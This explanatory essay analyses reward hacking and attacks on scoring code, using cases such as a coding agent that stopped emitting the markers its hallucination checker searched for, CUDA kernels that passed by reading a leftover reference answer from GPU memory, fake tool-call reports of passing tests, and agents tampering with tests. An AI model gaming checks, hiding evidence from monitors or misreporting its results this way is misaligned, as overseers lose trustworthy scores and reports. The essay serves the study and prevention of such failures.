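Charles Ofria, a digital evolution researcher at Michigan State University, wanted to know how organisms adapt to a high mutation rate. The organisms were programs that copied themselves and competed inside a computer. As Lehman and colleagues explain, this type of experiment needs no fitness function, because programs that replicate faster leave more descendants. Ofria's system also ran an organism's code faster if it performed certain tasks, which let it replicate faster.

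A population under heavy mutation can improve by replicating faster or by evolving code that mutations are less likely to damage. Ofria wanted to study only the second, so the replication rate had to stay constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment, and measured how fast it replicated there. The system then eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

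Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then started to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. The test recorded no replication, so the mutants stayed in the population, where the inputs were different and the mutants replicated faster than their parents. To pass the test, a program only needs to compare one input with a stored number and halt if they match.

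The filter had created the selection pressure for this behavior. It removed every mutant that was fast both in the test and outside it. The only fast mutants to survive were slow in the test, and they outbred everything else.

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main population, so organisms could no longer use the inputs to detect the test. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because the organisms had begun to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that does a task half the time has a 50% chance of not doing it during the test, and so of passing. If it passes, it returns to the population and gets the extra speed half the time.

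A simple model shows why a middling rate might do well. Let p be the chance that an organism does the task on any occasion. It passes the test with probability 1 − p. If its gain in speed afterwards is proportional to p, its prospects depend on

p × (1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half. Lehman and colleagues mention half as an example, so the real rates may have been different. Higher rates could also get through, because the same mutation can arise many times and only one of the mutants has to pass. The system ran the test only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed didn't face it again.

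Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking replication rates along each line of descent. As the experiment ran, he eliminated any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Because he was now measuring the same behaviour that gave an organism its advantage, an organism could pass only by replicating no faster than its ancestors, as he had intended.

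Both earlier versions of the test correctly measured what happened during testing. But a faultless scorer would have reported how fast each mutant replicated in the population, and the mutants would have failed. These therefore count as attacks on the scorer under the scorer swap, even though the organisms never altered the test.

### An agent that stopped logging markers

Ofria's organisms gave the test a false sample of their behaviour. In a recent search, a candidate removed the signs that the checker needed.

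*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-driven evolutionary search over coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The search picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement, and builds it into a new version of its own program. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code. In the main experiment, 80 rounds raised the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, from 20% to 50%.

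A smaller experiment used the same search to fix a fault in the agents. When the conversation became very long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result in plain text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though none had run.

Zhang and colleagues scored each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for having no invented tool use in its log. If the log had no invented tool use, the agent could earn up to one more point for using real tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

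Whenever the agent used a tool, its program added special markers to the record. To detect invented tool use, a checking function searched for these markers in the plain text that the model had written. Real tool use never put markers there, so finding one meant that the model was imitating the record of a tool call. The model presumably copied the markers from the records of earlier, real calls.

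The search ran for 150 rounds and produced two agents that stood out, which the paper numbers 96 and 114.

Agent 96 scored 1.67, the average of 2, 2 and 1, so it may have fallen short on only one of the three tasks. Its ancestors had first improved the logging to make invented tool use easier to detect. Later versions tried several fixes, such as deleting an invented tool call from the text when the program could tell that no tool had run.

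Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the markers for a tool's name, input and result with a single record under ordinary labels, although the instructions prohibited changing the markers. The model could still invent tool use, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the checking function found none. It is less clear how the agent earned the second point on each task, which required real tool use. The scorer may have found evidence of that elsewhere in the log.

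The checking function was fail-open in the same way as GenProg's test for the deleted answer file. It gave full marks whenever it found no markers in the text, whether the model had behaved well or the program had stopped making markers. The underlying weakness was that the candidate's own code produced the markers, and the search was meant to rewrite that code.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents while the agents modified themselves. They report that this sort of cheating happened more often when the functions were visible, but they give no counts. The result is plausible, because an agent that can read the function can see what it searches for. Hiding the functions did not eliminate the cheating, since Agent 114 got its perfect score while they were hidden.

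It is unclear from the new code whether the model meant to escape detection, and the score would have been perfect either way. A comment in it describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which a programmer might do just to tidy the code.

The paper treats agent 96 as the honest one, but one of the remedies in its lineage is similar to the trick. Deleting an invented tool call is an improvement because it keeps the agent from acting on a false result, but it also removes text that the checking function would have searched. The score alone therefore can't distinguish this remedy from a program that deletes the text only from the log. Such a program would also raise the score, but the text would stay in the conversation and the agent would still act as if its tests had passed.

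### An answer left in memory

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that sped up common machine learning operations by 10 to 100 times. Some of its programs had passed the correctness check without doing the computation.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework. Kernels are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The tasks come from KernelBench, a set of 250 operations written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Each kernel has to produce the same output as the PyTorch version, within a small tolerance, and its score is how many times faster it runs than that version.

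The system first translates the PyTorch code into a working kernel, then starts an evolutionary search for faster ones. In each round it shows a group of language models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asks for new ones. It tests four proposals and adds them to an archive. Occasionally it asks a model to combine kernels that use different approaches. The published archive held 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 had passed the correctness check.

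A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested some of these kernels and found that the system had cheated. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes Sakana's statement that a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" let the system avoid the correctness check. *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the group that maintains the benchmark, lists an exploit that fits this description, in which a kernel does nothing and the scoring code reads the kernel's output from memory that already holds the reference answer.

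With PyTorch's usual memory management, the exploit can work like this:

1. The scoring code generates random inputs and runs the PyTorch reference. The correct answer now sits in a block of GPU memory.
2. The scoring code keeps a copy for the comparison and releases the original block. PyTorch doesn't erase a released block. It holds on to it for the next request of the same size.
3. The candidate starts and asks for an empty block for its output. The output has the same size as the reference answer, so PyTorch hands over the block from step 1, with the correct answer still in it.
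4. The candidate's kernel writes nothing, or only part of the output.
5. The checker compares the candidate's block with its copy of the answer, and they match.
6. The timer measures a kernel that had little or nothing to do, and reports an enormous speedup.

Asking for uncleared memory, as in step 3, is normal practice because a correct kernel overwrites the whole block. So a kernel can pass this way by mistake. If a bug makes it fill only the first tenth of its output, the other nine tenths already hold the correct values. It also runs faster than a complete kernel, so the search ranks it higher and gives it to the language models as an example to build on.

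Lange and colleagues had checked their best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. If those checks used the same scoring code, testing more inputs wouldn't have helped, because the reference would have computed the correct answer for each input and left it in the same place. Running the candidate before the reference would have exposed the fault.

The kernel submitted the checker's own reference answer, which was still in memory, as its output. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, wrote that the system had essentially marked its own homework, but the checker did the marking, and its comparison in step 5 was correct. A faultless scorer would have cleared the memory first, and the kernel would then have returned zeros or rubbish, so this was an attack on the scorer.

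Sakana knew that something like this could happen. According to Halfacree, the company had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Neither the company's statement nor the version of the report that admits the fault gives a count of the cases in which the later exploit worked. The statement says "in a number of cases", while the report says "in a small percentage of cases".

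### How much of the speed was real

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues presented a revised system and a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran the new system on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks, then left out the tasks they judged to be flawed.

| Figure | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|
| February announcement, common operations | 10 to 100 times |
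| February report, median over all 250 tasks | 1.34 times |
| February report, median over the 186 tasks with a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch | 1.52 times |
| September paper, average over 200 tasks | 3.13 times |
| September paper, average without the flawed tasks | 1.49 times |

The medians in the February report were modest from the start, because a few extreme values barely affect a median. Suppose 97 kernels are really 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and 3 are falsely measured as 100 times as fast. The median speedup is still 1.5, but the average is almost 4.5. The headline claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times came from the extreme end of the results, where false speedups are concentrated.

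On all 200 tasks, the revised system also seemed far better than the language model in *Kevin* (2025), which was trained to write kernels with rewards for correctness and speed. When Lange, Sun and colleagues looked more closely, they found that their large speedups came mostly from loopholes in the benchmark.

They left out nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, and those tasks must have averaged a speedup of about 5. But they excluded most of them only because a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the PyTorch reference to be inefficient, so a task's exclusion doesn't show that its kernel cheated. The 1.49 figure estimates the system's speedup on sounder tasks and is not a retest of the February kernels.

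One example is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal and so only rescales the other matrix's rows. In February, Sakana reported a kernel that did this about 57 times as fast as PyTorch, and the September paper prints one that is 51 times as fast. The printed kernel does the computation by multiplying each row by one number, while the reference doesn't take advantage of the zeros. The kernel is faster than the reference, but the benchmark misstated its goal by rewarding that speedup, since a PyTorch programmer could get much of it by writing the reference sensibly.

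In another task, the correct output was always 1. The reference averages its data down to a single value at each position, then applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so a lone number always gets a share of 1. A kernel that hard-coded the value 1.0 ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its output was correct, so this was another misstated goal.

The tolerance created a different weakness. If the checker accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returns all zeros passes whenever every correct value is within 0.01 of zero. A softmax over 10,000 numbers produces values that average 0.0001, and for ordinary random inputs even the largest is usually below 0.01. Lange and colleagues therefore excluded every task whose outputs all fell between −0.01 and 0.01, along with tasks whose outputs barely changed when the inputs did.

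### Timers that miss the work

A kernel can also produce the right output but get a false time. A program on the main processor sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the GPU to finish. If the timer stops right after the work is sent, it measures only the time taken to send it. The scoring code has to wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists faulty waiting points among the common exploits.

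A related error involves streams, which are separate queues of GPU work. The timer puts a start marker and a stop marker in one stream. If the kernel does its computation in another, almost nothing runs between the markers, so the timer records almost no time. The computation may well have finished by the time the checker reads the output, so the kernel can also pass the correctness check.

The false speedups can be very large. One matrix multiplication in the current KernelBench takes PyTorch 3.81 milliseconds. If the timer records only 0.01 milliseconds of a candidate's run, the candidate appears to be 381 times as fast, even if it is slower than PyTorch. The output is correct, so checking it more carefully won't reveal the false timing.

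Very short tasks had the opposite problem. The original version of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. At that scale, starting a kernel can take longer than the computation itself. If starting takes 0.010 milliseconds and computing takes 0.003, making the computation three times as fast only reduces the total to 0.011. The maintainers made the data larger, so the same operation now takes 6.97 milliseconds.

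Two other exploits on the list got around the purpose of KernelBench, which was to test whether a model can write kernels. Some candidates called ready-made library functions and contained no new CUDA code. Others contained a new kernel but never called it, and got their answer from a simpler method. These outputs can be correct and the times real, and the benchmark's score measured only correctness and speed.

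The maintainers say that new exploits keep appearing after they patch the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. They recommend inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand, even if it passes every automatic check.

### Positive at every grid point

A checker's evidence can also be true but incomplete. Many mathematical conditions apply to infinitely many points, and a program can test only some of them. In a November 2025 paper, Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon" that arose partly from this limitation. The system exploited leaky verifiers, which tested a condition such as "positive everywhere" only at separate points. It also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

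Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that never goes below zero and has the smallest possible area under its curve. The best honest answer is zero everywhere, with an area of 0. The checker computes the area exactly, but it tests the sign only at 11 points: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now take the function

f(x) = 1 − A × sin²(10πx)

The sine is zero at all 11 points, so f equals 1 there for any A. Halfway between them the squared sine is 1, so f equals 1 − A. The squared sine averages one half over the interval, so the area is 1 − A/2.

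| A | Value at the 11 points | Value halfway between them | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 100 | 1 | −99 | −49 |

Every row passes the positivity test. Each increase of 2 in A improves the score by 1, without limit, so a search that reaches this family of functions can keep improving its score by staying within it. The search can get there by trying functions that oscillate and keeping the ones that score well, without any information about where the grid points are.

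A finer grid catches this function but not similar ones that oscillate faster. With 21 points, the checker would also test halfway between the old points and find the value 1 − A, but replacing 10π with 20π gives a function that passes again. Random points are harder to design around, but they can still miss a narrow dip. If a function is negative on a thousandth of the interval, 1,000 random points will all miss the dip about 37% of the time, however deep it is.

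Computing an area from sampled values fails in a similar way. With A at 100, the average of the 11 sampled values is 1, while the true area is −49. Something like this happened in the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried. They wanted a function that overlaps strongly with a copy of itself shifted by any amount between 0 and 1. The score was the smallest overlap, divided by the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, and they knew of one that scores 0.37.

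Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function. Each time, it eventually found a highly irregular one that suited the scorer's sampling. The fault was clear because the function's score exceeded an upper limit set by a theorem. Without that limit, a function that scored only slightly too high could have passed for a discovery. In hindsight, they would have allowed only step functions with fixed step widths, which are flat between steps and so cannot contain a hidden spike.

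Better checks use up more of the evolved program's fixed time budget, so a checker that is ten times slower lets the program try roughly a tenth as many objects. Georgiev and colleagues compared two checkers for a problem about where certain functions last change sign. One, which they call leaky, was fast and used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds every number. The other was slower and used exact fractions. Rounding matters here because the functions touch zero at several places without crossing it, and a tiny error at such a place can create a false sign change or hide a real one.

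Another problem concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, and the score depended on a polynomial's largest or smallest size on a circle. The scorer sampled a limited number of points during the search, and the team rechecked the finished polynomials with more. The recheck catches false results, but only after the search has spent time on them. The risk of false results was smaller than in the sine example, because fixed coefficients limit how sharply a polynomial can turn between two samples.

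The direction of the errors also matters. In one problem AlphaEvolve looked for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two bends. The team divided space into small cells and counted only those that stayed entirely inside the corridor for the whole journey, so any error made the object look smaller than it was. They estimate the best object's volume at 1.84. The checker's figure was only 1.81, but this was still more than the estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

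## Why scoring code is a natural target

The corridor checker's errors could only count against a candidate. Most of the scorers described so far could also err in a candidate's favour, and many searches ended up at exactly those errors. A short argument explains why:

1. Selection responds only to the score.
2. Candidates can affect the machinery that computes the score.
3. That machinery has fail-open states, because people built it for honest inputs and honest mistakes.
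4. A search can reach those states more easily than it can reach a solution.

If all four premises hold, a search will usually find a false top score before a true one. None of the premises depends on intent, so the argument applies to random mutations as well as language models.

### Support for the premises

Almost by definition, selection responds only to the score. Once GenProg's wrapper had turned a crash into a zero, the search could not distinguish the crashed interpreter from a working one. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) accordingly treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator rather than of the searching agents.

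Candidates can affect the scorer in some searches but not in others. GenProg's candidates ran on the same machine as the answer files, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents wrote the log that their checker searched. The five-in-a-row network could only name a square, but its opponents had to store that square. Sims's creatures had no such way to affect the scorer, because they could only turn their joints.

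Fail-open states are common because people test a scorer on the cases they expect, as in GenProg's sanity check. The more conditions they overlook, the more likely it is that at least one produces a pass. If they overlook ten conditions, each with an independent one-in-five chance of producing a pass, the chance that at least one does is 89%.

The claim that exploits are easier to reach than solutions needs the most evidence. Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing what the researcher wanted. In program repair, 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches only deleted functionality, which supports this.

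In another example from their collection, Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetime which items are poisonous, so they changed which items were poisonous in every generation. But food and poison always alternated, so networks with almost no connections scored highly by reversing their most recent result and ignoring the item in front of them.

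Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels so that small robots would drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers with small corrections. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Spinning works for a very large range of connection strengths, whereas the textbook design needs them to be delicately balanced.

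Spinning was an acceptable solution and even turned out to be more robust, but the case shows a search arriving at the behaviour that filled more of its search space. An exploit has the same advantage whenever many different candidates can trigger it, as with the PHP interpreter crashes.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose that every candidate is an independent draw. With probability e it hits an exploit, meaning any false top score, and with probability s it is a real solution. The first top scorer is then an exploit with probability

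e / (e + s)

and a run of N candidates contains at least one exploit with probability

1 − (1 − e)^N

The table uses a solution probability of 1 in 10 million.

| | e = 1 in 100,000 | e = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first top scorer is an exploit | 99% | 9% |
| Chance that 200,000 candidates include an exploit | 86% | 0.2% |
| Average number of candidates until the first top scorer | 99,000 | 9.1 million |

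*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that is rare in a model's ordinary output can become common after selection. Here an error that affects one in 100,000 candidates affects 99 in 100 winners.

The bottom row shows that repairing a scorer makes the search look worse. In the example, it takes about 90 times as long to find anything. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a similar effect in a coding agent trained with and without a monitor that penalised known shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. Without the monitor, the agent passed the tests on an average of 68.8% of tasks across three versions of SWE-bench, but 28.6 percentage points of that came from runs that used shortcuts. With the monitor, it passed 61.1%, of which 0.6 points came from shortcuts. Comparing only the overall pass rates would therefore favour the agent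 that solved fewer tasks without shortcuts.

The length of the search doesn't affect e / (e + s), so although a longer search is more likely to return something, what it returns is no more likely to be real. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about language models that write programs until one passes the tests. They took programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them on much larger hidden test suites. Programs from weaker models failed these suites more often. Some models were so unreliable that even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

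Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each false pass, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. In the two-number model, e and s never change, so every attempt has the same expected value, and a user should either continue until something passes or never start. Suppose instead that half the tasks have a 50% chance of a real solution at each attempt, the other half have a 0.1% chance, and every attempt has a 1% chance of a false pass. On the first attempt, about 4% of passes are false. By the eleventh, nearly all the easy tasks are finished, and about 87% of new passes are false.

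Most of these false passes came from gaps in the tests rather than attacks on the scorer. In the model, e includes both because it covers every route to a false top score.

### Distance and prior knowledge

Real searches make small changes to existing programs instead of drawing each candidate independently, so they are more likely to find an exploit one edit away than an equally rare one ten edits away.

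Suppose a repair needs two particular edits, and a mutation makes each of them once in 10,000 tries. If the half-finished repair scores no better than the original and the search discards it, both edits must occur in the same try, which happens once in 100 million tries. If the half-finished repair scores higher, the search keeps it and needs only about 20,000 tries. A score that rewards partial progress can make honest solutions much easier to find. GenProg usually had no partial progress to reward, while a single deletion was often enough to pass the tests.

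Evolution can sometimes cross a gap without such help. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Lenski's group in which about half the populations of self-copying programs evolved a complex logical operation. In two cases, the line of descent included a mutation that had halved fitness.

The model also assumes that a search tries candidates blindly. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured how much this matters for two of their own repair tools, SPR and Prophet. They examined 69 real defects from the benchmark on which GenProg had reported its 55 repairs. For 45 of the defects, no version of the search space contained a correct patch. For most of the others, the search space contained at most one. Plausible patches, which pass every test, were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and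 in some cases a thousand times as common.

With one correct patch among 500 plausible ones, a blind search would return the correct one first 0.2% of the time. SPR and Prophet did far better. In their standard configuration, the search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects, and the first patch to pass was correct for 11 of them with SPR and 15 with Prophet. Both tools tried correct patches early because they used information from outside the tests. SPR orders patches by hand-written rules, and Prophet orders them using what it has learned about the features of successful human patches.

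Long and Rinard also gave the tools larger search spaces, which contained correct patches for more defects. The tools often found fewer correct patches, because they had more candidates to test in the time available and encountered more incorrect patches that passed the tests before reaching the correct one.

The exception was PHP, whose test suite had at least ten times as many tests as any other program's. Plausible patches for PHP outnumbered correct ones by only tens to one, and for three defects every plausible patch was correct. But a strong test suite lowers e only if the code around it interprets the results correctly, and PHP was the program whose crashes GenProg's wrapper had counted as passes.

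A language model has a lot of outside information about what good programs look like, which should help it find honest solutions to tasks it understands. If it has read the scoring code, it may also be more likely to propose an exploit.

### When a score has no exploits

The model takes the existence of exploits for granted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a score could be free of them. They studied agents in environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. They call the proxy reward and the true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite ways:

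proxy value of A < proxy value of B, and true value of A > true value of B

Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe. If it ranks one policy above another, the higher-ranked policy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so cleaning the kitchen can at most make the other policy equally valuable to the owner.

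That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and only when a coin lands heads, while another always cleans just the kitchen. The first policy scores 0.5 under the proxy and the second scores 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies under consideration exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards values every policy equally. This holds for any set of policies in which action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction, even if the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

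For a finite set of policies, they prove that there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that doesn't just copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this result by adding a condition. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, the descriptions must not all lie on a single line.

Programs below a given length form a finite set, so the more hopeful theorem seems to be the one that applies to GenProg. But it only shows that a safe score exists, and whoever writes the tests still has to find it. The discouraging theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorems support the claim that loopholes are hard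 to avoid, but they don't give a value for e or a reason to think it is larger than s.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition of reward hacking. The proxy must agree reasonably well with the true reward for ordinary behaviour, and optimising the proxy must lead to a lower true reward than keeping the original policy. A PHP patch that crashed the interpreter would count, since the original program was better.

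Simulated worlds have a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a simulator and reality ranking two policies in opposite ways, and proves that it is just as unavoidable when policies can vary freely. The paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the safe number of steps is

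H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here ε is the size of reversal we will tolerate, and δ is the simulator's error in predicting the next state, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (always wrong). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold raises H only to 101. The formula would be of little use for Sims's swimmers, because a deterministic simulator that is always slightly off never predicts the exact next state, so δ is 1 and H is 2, however small the error.

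### Scores without a ceiling

A test suite has a top score, but a measure such as the speed of a GPU kernel does not. For open-ended measures, what matters is how large the scoring errors can get. Write the score as a sum:

score = true value + error

A search can keep only the candidates that score above a threshold. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of continually raising this threshold depends on the tail of the score's error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the selected candidates end up no better on average than unselected ones. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, their average true value rises without limit, provided that true values have no upper bound.

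Attacks on the scorer produce the dangerous kind of error because they leave almost every candidate's score unchanged and enormously inflate a few. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one candidate in 100,000 has 100 points added to its score regardless of its quality.

| Score required | Honest candidates that reach it | Share of selected candidates with a false score | Average true value of those selected |
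|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 0.7% | 3.3 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 97% | 0.1 |

Raising the threshold helps up to about 3.5, but raising it further reverses nearly all of the gain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for several ways of choosing among a language model's answers. If the true reward is bounded, then as selection on the proxy gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once.

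Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models used to train language models and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They also point out that error and true value are probably not independent in practice, and that light tails alone then give no protection. In their counterexample, middling candidates get noisy scores while very good and very bad ones get accurate scores. The highest scores go to middling candidates whose scores were inflated by noise, so strong selection again gains nothing.

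Selection can also do harm when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example of the strong form in which candidates with little true value tend to have the largest errors. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter, and raising the score further pushes it towards the minimum. They also show that if the true value and the error both follow bell curves, and the true value varies more than the error, selection keeps improving the true value even when the two are correlated.

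Many attacks on the scorer resemble the harmful case because the exploit replaces the work. For example, a kernel that computes nothing gets the best time, and a crashed interpreter can't run any of its tests.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe, but it doesn't prevent false passes. For example, GenProg's fitness score had a maximum, and programs that crashed reached it.

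### Stories chosen for being surprising

The cases behind this argument come largely from a collection whose organisers were looking for surprises, so attacks on the scorer may seem common only because they are memorable. Lehman and colleagues count 32 anecdotes, but the collection has 27 headed stories, several of which contain more than one case. The 16 stories about exceeded expectations and resemblances to biology include no clear example of an unwanted high score. The other 11 contain 20 separate cases, which are sorted below using the scorer and world swaps.

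| Kind | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the scorer | 3 | Deleted answer files; organisms that stopped replicating under test; five-in-a-row crashes |
| Physics exploit, including bugs in game worlds | 6 | Sims's swimmers; Sims's jumpers; Cheney's vibrating robots; NERO's wall-walkers; Punch's carbon atoms; Q\*bert's blinking platforms |
| Misstated goal | 5 | Sims's falling towers; Krcah's jumpers; the empty sorted list; the 20-metre lens; Schoenauer's rock layouts |
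| Doubtful | 4 | Feldt's overflow; programs that slept forever; alternating food and poison; luring the enemy in Q\*bert |
| No unwanted high score | 2 | The robot arm with a disabled motor; a robot that forced open its disabled gripper |

Only three cases in this collection are clear attacks on the scorer. Three of the doubtful cases could also be attacks: Feldt's overflow, the sleeping programs, and the networks that relied on the order of the food. Counting them would make six attacks, compared with at least six physics exploits and five misstated goals, so attacks on the scorer are not the most common failure in the collection.

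The argument that scoring code is a natural target applies best to searches whose candidates are programs or send data to other programs. All three clear attacks came from such searches. Much of the collection, however, concerns simulated bodies. Every candidate in a simulation acts on the simulated world, but only some can reach the scorer, so the floor and the water are more natural targets for a virtual creature.

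The collected stories could overstate or understate how common these attacks are. People remember a program that deletes the answers, but nobody can report an attack that went unnoticed, and a slightly inflated score looks like ordinary progress. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they meet surprises, but a survey would still miss the unnoticed cases.

A suspicious score can also come from a valid solution. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. The researchers expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested the solution on every possible input, and it worked on all of them. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the system evaluated them.

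Counts from a complete set of results are better evidence of frequency than any collection of anecdotes. Qi and colleagues checked all 55 repairs that GenProg reported, and 37 failed even on the tested inputs. But that figure comes from one tool with a badly flawed scorer, and not all 37 were attacks.

### Scorers that candidates cannot reach

The strongest objection is that the argument fails if candidates can't affect the scorer. For example, a program can't delete an answer file on a machine it can't access, however long the search runs.

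*The Verification Horizon* reports data from a partly protected system. The Qwen Team had removed later changes from the code histories that its agents could read, and had cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 60% of the agents' runs passed the tests, compared with 47% of runs that tampered with the tests and 41% of runs that tampered with the surrounding evaluation code. These figures may understate how well tampering worked, because agents may have tried it mostly on tasks they couldn't solve. Still, they don't suggest that tampering was an easy route to a high score.

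Runs that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, which was better than average. A faultless scorer would also pass a copied fix that works, so the problem was a misstated goal, not an attack on the scorer. The team wanted agents that could debug, but it rewarded working patches from any source. Protecting the scorer does not prevent this kind of failure, and may leave it as the easiest one for a search to reach.

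Nor can protection remove the candidate's own output, which a scorer has to read. The five-in-a-row network needed only a pair of coordinates.

Proof checkers come closest to an e of zero. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof the checker accepts is correct, so a search can try any number of candidates without accumulating false passes. But the checker can only check the theorem it is given, and someone has to state that theorem correctly.

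## What makes a scoring system hard to attack

The argument that scoring code is a natural target no longer holds if designers make any one of its premises false. They can keep candidates from reaching the scorer, have the scorer return a failure whenever something goes wrong, or add a second measure that doesn't share the first one's faults.

### Three programs that should never pass

Weimer's slides suggest asking of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass it. Their two examples of bad tests are one that passes any program that finishes within ten seconds and one that passes any program whose output lacks a known bad string.

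Suppose the tests for a faulty sorting program include both of these, plus a third that has the program sort the list 2, 1, 2 and compares its output with the stored answer 1, 2, 2. The runner stops every program after ten seconds, passes on whatever the program printed, and ignores the exit status.

| Test | Empty program | Infinite loop | Program that always crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes within ten seconds | Pass | Fail | Pass |
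| Output doesn't contain "error" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Output is 1, 2, 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The suite as a whole rejects all three programs, but their partial scores could still mislead a search. At one point per test, the empty program scores 2, while a program that sorts most lists correctly but stops with an error message on duplicates scores only 1. A search that breeds from the best scorers would therefore favour the empty program.

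These questions would have exposed the check for sorted order, the libtiff scripts that read only an exit code, and the wrapper that counted PHP crashes as passes. They would have missed the web server without POST, because an empty program can't serve the home page, and the deleted answer file, because an empty program leaves the file in place and fails the comparison. A test author could catch the deleted-file fault with a fourth dummy program that deletes every file it can reach.

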